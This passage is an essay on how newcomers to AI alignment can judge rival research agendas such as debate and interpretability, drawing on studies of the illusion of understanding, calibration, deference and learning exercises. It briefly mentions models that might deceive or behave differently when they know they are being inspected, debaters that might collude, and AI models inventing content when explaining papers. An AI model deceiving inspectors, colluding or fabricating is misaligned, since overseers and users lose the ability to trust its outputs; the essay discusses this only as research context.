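The claim that the knowledge is shallow has the best support. BlueDot's participants could outline RLHF but mostly couldn't explain its central step, and undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course still tended to sort physics problems by the objects in them. The experiment with mixed paintings weakens the claim a little, because it suggests that people who compare cases can notice deeper features early. A newcomer might therefore have a better grasp of how debate and interpretability differ than of how either works. Shallow knowledge can also be accurate, since what BlueDot's participants said about RLHF was correct, including how it fails.

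Whether people overrate this knowledge depends on what you ask them about. Several findings suggest that they do:

- People lowered their ratings after trying to explain zippers and helicopters, though ratings fell somewhat even among people who explained nothing.
- Students in an introductory finance class increasingly claimed to know terms that didn't exist.
- People who had learned a little about GPS became more confident about GPS material they hadn't covered.

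The main evidence on the other side comes from readers of a short text on natural selection, whose confidence rose about as much as their knowledge of what the text explained. The low correlation between readers' ratings of their understanding and their test scores doesn't support either side, because it shows only that readers can't easily tell which texts they understood best.

For alignment agendas, the finance and GPS results probably matter more than the natural selection result, because an opinion about a whole agenda is mostly about research the reader hasn't seen.

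Newcomers can overrate their knowledge of alignment agendas without being overconfident in how they rank them, and vice versa. A reader could wrongly believe she can explain how debate works and still say she has no idea whether it will succeed, because she knows experts disagree. The graduate who got better at spotting disagreements may be in this position. Someone else could know how little she has read and still feel certain that interpretability is a dead end, because a researcher she admires seemed to say so. Nobody appears to have asked newcomers how sure they are of their rankings, so we don't know how common either case is.

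A better argument for the same conclusion doesn't depend on an illusion of understanding. Even experts get too little feedback on which agendas will matter to justify much confidence in their rankings. A newcomer who is 90% sure of her ranking is therefore overconfident, however well she understood her readings. Someone with shallow knowledge may still be well calibrated if she favors debate with only 55% confidence.

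Other experiments suggest, but do not establish, that newcomers to alignment will drift towards the 90%. People who read only one side of a legal dispute became more confident than people who read both. As people read more about a single patient, they became more confident but no more accurate.

### Why overconfidence doesn't settle what to do

Newcomers who are too sure of their rankings may still have reason to act on them. Suppose the engineer is going to spend next year working on either debate or interpretability. Correcting her overconfidence might take her from 90% to 52% sure that debate will matter more. She would still favour debate, so, all else being equal, she should make the same choice as before.

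Everything else is seldom equal, and overconfidence does harm when it isn't. Suppose an interpretability researcher offers to mentor a newcomer, and his help would double her output. For simplicity, a year of unaided work counts as 1 if it goes to the agenda that turns out to matter more, and as 0 if it goes to the other.

| How sure she is that debate will matter more | Expected value of a year on debate | A year on interpretability without the mentor | A year on interpretability with the mentor |
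|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Debate comes out ahead in both rows if there is no mentor. With the mentor, she should choose debate only if she is more than 67% sure of it, so she would accept his offer at 52% and turn it down at 90%. A weak opinion therefore does harm when she lets it outweigh something she has better grounds for, such as how much a mentor would help, which of the two kinds of work she is good at, or how easily she could switch if it went badly.

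If the engineer decides that her opinion is too poorly founded to act on and stays in her old job, she is also making a career choice, and her six weeks of reading don't support that choice any better.

Newcomers should have stronger grounds for acting on an opinion about rival agendas when the action is hard to undo or mainly affects other people. If debate seems slightly more promising than interpretability, that is reason enough for a newcomer to spend three months on a debate project, but not to persuade a friend to turn down an interpretability job or advise a donor to stop funding interpretability research.

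A person can even work full-time on an agenda that she thinks is probably mistaken. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), Nanda imagines a world with ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things. He would think each of them 10% likely to be right, but he would get far more research done by picking one at random, adopting that person's views completely and working on that person's agenda. He thinks this is a much better bet, even if only one of the ten is right.

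If 100 newcomers each choose one of ten agendas at random, each agenda will get about ten people. If they all choose the one with the clearest introductory article, or all defer to the same famous researcher, the other nine will get nobody. A newcomer's own weak opinion can therefore help the field a little, as long as it differs from other newcomers' opinions.

### Four kinds of opinion

"Debate is more promising than interpretability" can express several different opinions, and survey reading is a much better basis for some of them than for others.

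| Kind of opinion | What the engineer might say | How well survey reading supports it |
|---|---|---|
| What an agenda claims | "Debate is meant to help people judge answers they couldn't check alone." | Well, at least in outline |
| Which assumptions divide the agendas | "Debate needs a judge who can follow the arguments, and interpretability doesn't." | Partly, and better if the readings compare agendas |
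| Which agenda is likelier to succeed | "Debate will probably work, and interpretability won't." | Hardly at all |
| Which agenda to try next | "I'll spend three months on a debate project." | Well enough for a shortlist |

The engineer can usually trust what she has read about an agenda's claims if the source was reliable and she remembers it correctly. Most participants BlueDot Impact interviewed had asked AI models to explain difficult material. The models sometimes made things up, especially if people hadn't given them the paper, and participants found out only in the discussion session. The engineer can fairly easily check an explanation of an agenda's main claim against the abstract of the original paper.

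Assumptions are harder, because the short texts often leave them out or mention them without explaining what depends on them. BlueDot's interviewers found that people were confused about inner and outer alignment, one of the more useful distinctions for comparing agendas. Outer alignment is about whether developers reward a model for the right thing, and inner alignment is about whether the trained model actually aims at it. Debate is mainly meant to improve the reward, while interpretability could help people check what the trained model aims at. Someone who mixes up the two problems may think debate and interpretability are rival solutions, when a researcher would see them as addressing different questions. According to Jones, one facilitator on the same course also suggested that the techniques it taught didn't help people understand how to address the fundamental problems of alignment.

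A newcomer can learn more by talking to researchers. Nanda used to ask them why, concretely, their work would reduce the risk from AI, and where they most disagreed with other researchers. He then repeated their answers in his own words and asked what he had got wrong. He also found that some people work on an agenda because they think it is the most important, and others because they enjoy it or are good at it. The engineer should therefore be careful about assuming that researchers consider their own agenda the most important.

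She has very little evidence about which agenda is more likely to succeed. When Nanda wrote the post, he had been doing safety research full-time for more than a year and described himself as still very confused. He points out that a doctorate takes several years to give someone an inside view of one narrow area, and that whether advanced AI is an existential risk is a harder question than most thesis topics. Whether a whole agenda will succeed is probably harder too. A six-week course could give someone a few good reasons to lean one way, but calling interpretability a "dead end" means claiming that it will almost certainly not turn out to be useful, and no introductory text could justify that.

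Choosing what to try next is easier, because it also depends on facts a newcomer knows about herself better than any researcher does. She knows whether she likes running experiments, how long she can live without a salary, and who has offered to help her. Reading short accounts of ten agendas is a sensible way to find three worth a closer look. Nanda took a year out after university to do three internships, on mathematical theory, fairness in machine learning, and interpretability. He then took a job in interpretability. He wasn't sure it was the best option, but he expected he could leave within a few months if it went badly.

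A newcomer who does a short project will mostly learn whether the work suits her, and much less about whether the agenda will succeed. She will also need help choosing the project. Jones thought research taste was the skill BlueDot's participants still lacked, and even an agenda with excellent prospects contains plenty of bad projects.

### Whether a newcomer needs an inside view

Newcomers hear a lot of advice to think for themselves about AI safety. Nanda took it to mean that he had to work out which research directions were useful before he graduated, and that it was shameful to work on something just because clever people recommended it. He found this so stressful that he nearly gave up on the field. He now tells people that an inside view is optional, that it forms slowly, and that they can act without one.

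He isn't convinced that forming one's own "inside view" is a good way to reach true beliefs, because it is usually easy to find people who are cleverer and have thought about the problem for longer. He thinks an inside view is more useful for motivation and for doing good research. It can also keep a community from fooling itself, since people may otherwise count each other's borrowed opinions as independent evidence. So he tries to keep two separate opinions, one based only on his own reasoning and one that takes other people's views into account, and he relies mostly on the second for big decisions.

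His case for deference is weaker for agendas than for most things. He suggests asking whether an expert would find out if she were wrong, which makes him comfortable disagreeing with many moral philosophers but not with most algebraic geometers, since a mathematician discovers whether a proof works. Alignment researchers are like the geometers when they judge an experiment, but like the philosophers when they predict which agenda will matter. The engineer could apply this to Nanda too, and trust him more on what interpretability methods can do today than on how useful they will be in ten years.

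Other researchers put much more weight on inside views, at least for people who will do independent research. They argue that inside views improve the research, not that they make opinions more accurate. When an expert recommends a topic, she reduces a detailed picture of the problem to a few words, and someone who hears only those words doesn't know what would count as progress.

Suppose the interpretability researcher tells the engineer to look for signs of deception inside a model. She picks a small model and a definition of deception that are easy to work with. After four months, she gets a result he can't use, because he was worried about models that know someone is inspecting them. If she has a 2% chance of producing something useful this way and a 20% chance on a debate problem she understands, a useful interpretability result would have to be more than ten times as valuable as a useful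 debate result for his suggestion to be better. The debate problem could therefore be the better choice for her even if she trusts his judgment over her own about which agenda matters more.

A mentor can close most of this gap, because he can tell her in the first week that she has chosen the wrong definition. The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to. Nanda agrees that research needs a detailed picture of why the work matters, and he says that a mentor's job is largely to lend one. He is also thinking of engineers, research assistants and operations staff, who can do useful work under someone else's direction. An engineer who wants to pick her own debate problems needs an inside view of debate, but she doesn't need one of all ten agendas, and having one wouldn't make her a good judge of which will succeed.

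Researchers also differ on how people get inside views. Nanda thinks they come from doing research and talking to people, and he suggests spending as little as ten hours on an idea and then writing it up. Some researchers say they formed their views mainly by reading and thinking for months. Both may be right, but for different questions. Researchers can test whether an interpretability method works on today's models, but an overall picture of the danger has to come largely from argument because they can't experiment on systems that don't exist yet.

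Useful interpretability experiments need little computing power, so a newcomer could sensibly limit general reading to a month at most and then start on projects that last a few days each. Through these projects, the engineer would regularly discover her mistakes, which she couldn't do in her course. But these would be mistakes about experiments. Her ranking of the agendas might not change, or she might grow fond of whichever one she had tried.

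### Objections that newcomers keep to themselves

Telling newcomers how little they know may discourage some who already say too little. The people BlueDot Impact interviewed didn't want to feel stupid when they couldn't follow technical material. Some group members hesitated to offer answers, and some people spoke up less after switching groups. One graduate who replied to Clifford regretted not being more active in discussions and advised others to give themselves "a chance to be wrong". People can also underrate themselves, as some ARENA participants thought they had.

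The engineer could easily have a good objection. Software engineers check each other's changes before release, and she has probably seen a colleague approve a very long change after barely reading it. She might wonder whether a human judge would do the same near the end of a long debate. That would threaten the assumption that the judge gets the final check right, and her job has taught her more about this kind of lapse than her course did. A debate researcher may have a good answer, or he may have spent so long on the mathematical version that he has given little thought to tired judges. If she keeps quiet because she thinks she isn't an expert, neither of them will find out whether he has an answer.

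The newcomer can raise this objection without knowing whether debate will work. The objection would be just as useful if debate were the best agenda, because researchers working on it would still have to solve the problem. The evidence about overconfidence is a reason to doubt her verdict on debate, but it has little bearing on her objection, which a researcher can assess without knowing how much she has read.

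Nanda recommends asking about anything that might be wrong. He reckons that the researchers will be right 90% of the time, in which case the newcomer learns something, and will have missed something the other 10%. These figures are loose, and 10% may be too high for a beginner. But if each question takes five minutes, the researchers would spend only 50 minutes answering questions for each real gap they learned about. At 2% they would spend just over four hours, which still seems little time for an agenda that people may work on for years.

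Newcomers who would rather not ask a researcher in person can ask online. For example, the thread *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)* tells people that they needn't look for the answer before asking, and that anything that confuses them probably confuses others.

Silence can also make a group look more united than it is. Suppose six of the eight people in a discussion group doubt that debate would work if the two AI systems colluded, but each assumes that the others have understood something she missed. All eight may nod, and each doubter will go home thinking that everyone else disagrees with her. Some newcomers even learn to talk like the enthusiasts around them and leave out their own doubts. Others read the standard books, take a course and still have no settled opinion, partly because they can't tell what the people they disagree with are assuming, and partly because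 they worry about what their friends would think. Another reading list is unlikely to help them much, but they might get further by talking with someone who is willing to explain what he believes and listen to their doubts.

The engineer could keep her doubts about interpretability but drop her verdict that the researcher's agenda is a dead end, since he would probably just disagree with it. If she instead asks how he would know that he had missed the part of the model that matters, he has to explain, and she can ask this without being confident about anything.

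## Exercises that bring self-assessment closer to real understanding

Telling people their score on a test removed most of their overconfidence about natural selection, but most alignment agendas have no such test, so newcomers have to check their understanding in other ways. Psychologists have studied several exercises that need only a text and some paper. Some mainly make people feel less knowledgeable, while others help them remember more or identify the texts they haven't understood.

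### Explaining how something works

Trying to explain something step by step usually lowers people's ratings of how well they understand it. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues tested whether explaining political policies, such as a national flat tax, sanctions on Iran and merit pay for teachers, also makes people hold their opinions less strongly (*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, 2013).

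In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies and then explained how two of them work. Their average rating for those two fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. They also said how strongly they were for or against each policy, and Fernbach and colleagues scored each answer's distance from neutral on a scale of 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who gave their positions both before and after explaining, the average distance fell from 1.41 to 1.28. This is a small change, equivalent to about one answer in eight moving one point towards neutral.

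Some of these people may have felt obliged to back down after writing a poor explanation. The other 111 therefore gave their positions only after explaining, so they had no earlier answer to back down from. Their average was 1.19, which was also lower than the first group's average before explaining.

The second experiment compared explaining a policy with listing reasons for one's position on it. A reason can be a value or something a person has heard, so people can list several without knowing how the policy works. Explaining again made people's positions more moderate, while listing reasons left them unchanged. But the analysis included only 112 people, and the difference between the two groups was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

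In the third experiment, people got a 20-cent bonus that they could keep or donate to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Among those who began with strong positions, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

Later researchers have mostly failed to find the moderation. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. They preregistered all three studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. Explaining lowered people's ratings of their understanding, as before, but didn't make their positions more moderate. Justifying a position made people hold it more strongly, as older research had found.

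Two other attempts also failed. *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues* (Yılmaz, 2021), a master's thesis, reports two replications with 241 and 250 people. Explaining did no more than listing reasons to lower either people's ratings of their understanding or the strength of their positions. *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found that their positions were more extreme when they had set out their understanding of a policy. The policies were more controversial than the original ones, and the city had recently been through a political conflict, so people may have been unusually unwilling to moderate their positions.

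Some evidence still suggests that explaining an issue may moderate people's opinions. *Extremism, knowledge, and overconfidence in the covid-19 restriction times* found that the people whose ratings of their understanding fell most after explaining also tended to moderate their views most. Fernbach and colleagues had found a similar correlation. But people who simply give milder answers to every question the second time would also produce this correlation. A later experiment found that explaining moderated opinions on issues people judged by their consequences, but not on issues where they held a value they wouldn't trade away. Opinions about research agendas seem closer to the first kind. However, Yılmaz made a similar distinction between moral and non-moral issues and found no extra moderation on either.

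In Humiston's (2023) *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, people who had tried to explain a policy changed their position less in response to an argument than people who hadn't explained anything. Humiston had expected the attempt to make them easier to persuade.

An earlier experiment by Meyers and colleagues had a more hopeful result. After failing to explain an economic issue, people moved further towards the consensus of professional economists than towards the same consensus among the general public. This happened even when the thing they had tried to explain was unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off. Failing to explain something may therefore make people readier to defer to experts without making them more open to arguments. That is less useful in alignment, where the engineer would still have to decide which experts to defer to.

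A newcomer who writes out how debate, the alignment proposal, is supposed to work will probably feel that she understands it less well than before, and the page will show where she got stuck. She probably won't like debate any less, because her preference may depend on something other than the mechanism, such as trust in a researcher who works on it. If her opinion did become milder, it wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, although a mild opinion would suit a question on which even specialists have weak grounds for confidence.

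The result on justifying a position matters more to people who run courses. BlueDot's older session plan had participants vote on statements and then discuss why their votes differed, which may have strengthened opinions they had formed minutes earlier. A facilitator could instead ask participants to explain how each method works before anyone says which is best. Nobody appears to have tested this order in an alignment course, but it would be easy to try.

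### Summarising after a delay

Someone who has read about ten agendas can't write a full explanation of all of them every week. She needs to know which texts to reread, but readers are usually bad at telling which ones they understood least.

In *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts*, Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003) asked students to write five keywords that captured the essence of each text they read. One group wrote them immediately after reading, another wrote them after a delay, and a third wrote none. The students who waited judged most accurately which texts they had understood. They then made better choices about what to restudy and learned more as a result.

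*Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* reports a correlation of about 0.70 between adults' judgements of their understanding and their test scores when they wrote keywords for each text some time after reading it. Without this help, the correlation was 0.27. If the engineer ranked ten articles by how well she had understood them, she would put about 38 of the 45 pairs in the right order with delayed keywords, and 28 or 29 without them. Children judge their understanding less accurately. Their correlations are zero or lower without help, but delayed keywords raised the figure to about 0.40 among sixth-graders.

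Summaries can work in the same way. In Thiede and Anderson's experiments in *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy*, students in the delayed group read all the texts before summarising any of them, so the delay lasted only as long as it took to read the others. In *Why Do Delayed Summaries Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy?*, Anderson and Thiede (2008) had 87 students write summaries and again found that only the delayed ones helped.

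The delay seems to help because people forget the wording of a text faster than its meaning. Immediately after reading, the engineer could probably write "judge, jury, collusion, persuasion, 76%" without understanding how debate works. She could do the same for every other article, so she wouldn't learn from the exercise which ones she had understood. An hour later, she will have forgotten many of those words and will have to rely on her mental picture of what the text describes, which psychologists call a situation model. If she can still write "small claim the judge can check", she has probably kept part of the mechanism. If she can only think of "two AIs argue", she should reread the article.

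Anderson and Thiede found some support for this explanation. Students who summarised after a delay based their judgements more on the gist of a text, while those who summarised immediately relied more on details. A test of understanding mostly depends on the gist.

The best results come largely from one group of researchers, and some smaller experiments have found no improvement, so the correlation outside the laboratory will probably be lower than 0.70. The engineer could also rank all ten articles correctly by how well she understood them and still overrate her understanding of each one.

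Course participants could write five keywords for each of the week's readings, with the texts closed, just before the discussion, and then start with whichever text gave them the most trouble. The exercise takes very little time.

### Recalling instead of rereading

Once the engineer knows what to study again, she will probably reread it. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke compared rereading with recall in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006). In their second experiment, 180 students spent four five-minute periods on a short passage about science. Some read it in all four periods. Others spent one or three writing down everything they could remember, without looking at the passage or finding out what they had missed.

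At the end, the students predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they would remember the passage in a week. Half took a final test five minutes later, and the other half took it after a week.

| What students did in the four periods | Predicted memory, 1 to 7 | Recalled after five minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
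| Read in one, recalled in three | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read were the most confident and remembered the least a week later. They had read the passage about 14 times, while those who spent three periods recalling it had read it only three or four times. The students who only read did best on the test after five minutes, so their confidence had some basis, but they seem to have assumed that what felt fresh then would last.

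Many other experiments have found that practising recall helps people remember things for longer, so this part of the result is among the more reliable findings in the psychology of learning. The size of the benefit varies, though. In *Combatting rumors around the French election*, people read fact-checking articles, and some took a memory test immediately afterwards. A week later, those who had taken the test recalled 12% of an article's points, and those who hadn't recalled 9%. The untested group didn't reread the articles either, so rereading might have helped just as much.

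Writing the answer down is probably important. In *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*, Hausman and Kubik (2023) had some of their 210 participants wait before judging how well they had learned several passages, which they could no longer see. This didn't improve their comprehension a week later, even when the researchers also told them to recall the passages silently. People may not try very hard to recall something if nobody will see the result. Writing seems to matter for explanations too. *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* cites research in which thinking through an explanation lowered people's ratings of their understanding, but less than writing it out did.

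Roediger and Karpicke tested memory for the ideas in a passage, which isn't the same as understanding them. If the engineer practises recalling the five approaches in her introductory article, she will get better at listing them. She would do better to close the article and write down why an honest debater is supposed to win, then check her answer against the text.

### Doing instead of watching

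Courses also include recorded talks and demonstrations, in which a skilled person can make hard work look easy. Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien studied this in *Easier Seen Than Done* (2018), which reports six experiments with 2,225 people in total.

In Kardas and O'Brien's first experiment, people watched a video of someone pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes. Those who saw it 20 times rated their chances of doing the trick higher than those who saw it once. Kardas and O'Brien then let people try other skills. People who had watched a dart thrower 20 times expected to score more than people who had watched once, but they threw no better. The same happened with the moonwalk and with an online game.

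Repeated watching made people better at tracking which steps to take, but it couldn't teach them how the steps feel. In the last experiment, people watched someone juggle bowling pins, and some then held the pins without juggling them. Just feeling the pins tempered their belief that watching had made them better at juggling.

These experiments provide good evidence about watching but weaker evidence about reading. People who spent a similar amount of time reading instructions for the tablecloth trick, or thinking about it, didn't become more confident in the same way. The engineer is therefore more likely to have this illusion after watching a video of an interpretability researcher taking a model apart than after reading about it. The experiments measured how well people thought they could do something themselves, so she could overrate her ability to do interpretability research without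 overrating its prospects.

Trying a small version of the real task needn't take long. For debate, the engineer could act as the judge. A friend picks a short story the engineer hasn't read, writes a question about it with one right answer and one wrong one, and has a chatbot argue for each. The engineer has to choose between them without seeing the story. After a few rounds, she will know how convincing the case for a wrong answer can be, which is hard to learn from reading that the true answer may not be the more persuasive one.

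To test her understanding of interpretability, a newcomer could look at 20 snippets of text that strongly activate one neuron in a small model and write down what they have in common. She then tries to pick out the 10 snippets that activate the neuron from a new set of 20. Failing would show her how easy it is to invent a pattern that isn't there, though even if she succeeds, she has explained only one neuron in a small model.

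Neither task would show her which agenda will work, and a bad afternoon could easily put her off a good agenda. She should treat the experience as information about how hard the work is.

### A worked exercise for the debate agenda

The engineer can combine several of these exercises in an evening or two. Three days after her last reading on debate, she puts the texts away and writes down from memory how the method is supposed to work:

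1. Two AI systems give different answers to a question.
2. They argue, and each points out the other's mistakes.
3. A person reads the debate and picks a winner.
4. The honest system usually wins, because false claims are easier to attack.

She then compares this with a fuller account, such as the original paper on debate, and sees that her last step skips most of the difficulty. She hasn't explained how the honest system finds the false claim or why the judge would recognise it as false, so she writes both down as questions.

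Next, she uses her explanation to predict the result of an experiment she hasn't read. The study by Carro and colleagues would be a good choice for someone who doesn't know it yet. Its title gives away the main result, so a friend copies out the method for her and leaves out everything else. She learns that both people and weaker AI models acted as judges. She writes down a probability for each of two statements:

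- Human judges will be right more often after a debate than before it: 0.8.
- The weaker AI judges will also improve: 0.5.

Her second forecast is lower because she found a gap in her explanation. She can't say what would let a weak judge recognise a false claim, so she has little reason to expect an improvement.

To score a forecast, she takes the difference between her probability and what happened, counting 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false, and squares it:

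score = (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Her two probabilities could earn the following:

| Probability | Score if the statement is true | Score if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 0.5 | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |

The human judges improved and the weaker AI judges didn't, so she scores 0.04 and 0.25, an average of 0.145. If she had admitted that she had no idea and said 0.5 both times, she would have averaged 0.25. Saying 0.8 both times would have given her a worse average, 0.34.

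Squaring the error gives her a reason to write down what she believes. Suppose she thinks a statement is 60% likely. If she is right about that and writes 0.6, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she exaggerates and writes 0.8, it worsens to 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28.

She can learn almost nothing about her calibration from two scores, and not much more from five. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.8 to five separate statements and at least four turn out to be true. A well-calibrated forecaster would do that well about 74% of the time. But someone whose statements are true only 60% of the time, and who is therefore 20 points too confident, would still do it about 34% of the time. With 50 such forecasts, the first person would expect to be right about 40 times and the second about 30, so she could usually tell which one she resembled. The forecasts would have to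 come from many different papers, because results within one paper are often correlated.

Her score also depends on which questions she picks. She could get an excellent score by predicting only obvious results. She might also do well by always guessing that a new method will beat the old one, since researchers are more likely to publish a method that worked. It would help to have a few classmates forecast the same results so that she could compare her scores with theirs.

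Good scores would show that she can predict the results of experiments on current models. She can't yet score her opinion that debate is more promising than interpretability, because nobody knows the outcome. But she can write down smaller predictions that bear on it, such as whether debate will still help judges when the debaters are the next generation of models, and score them when the results come out.
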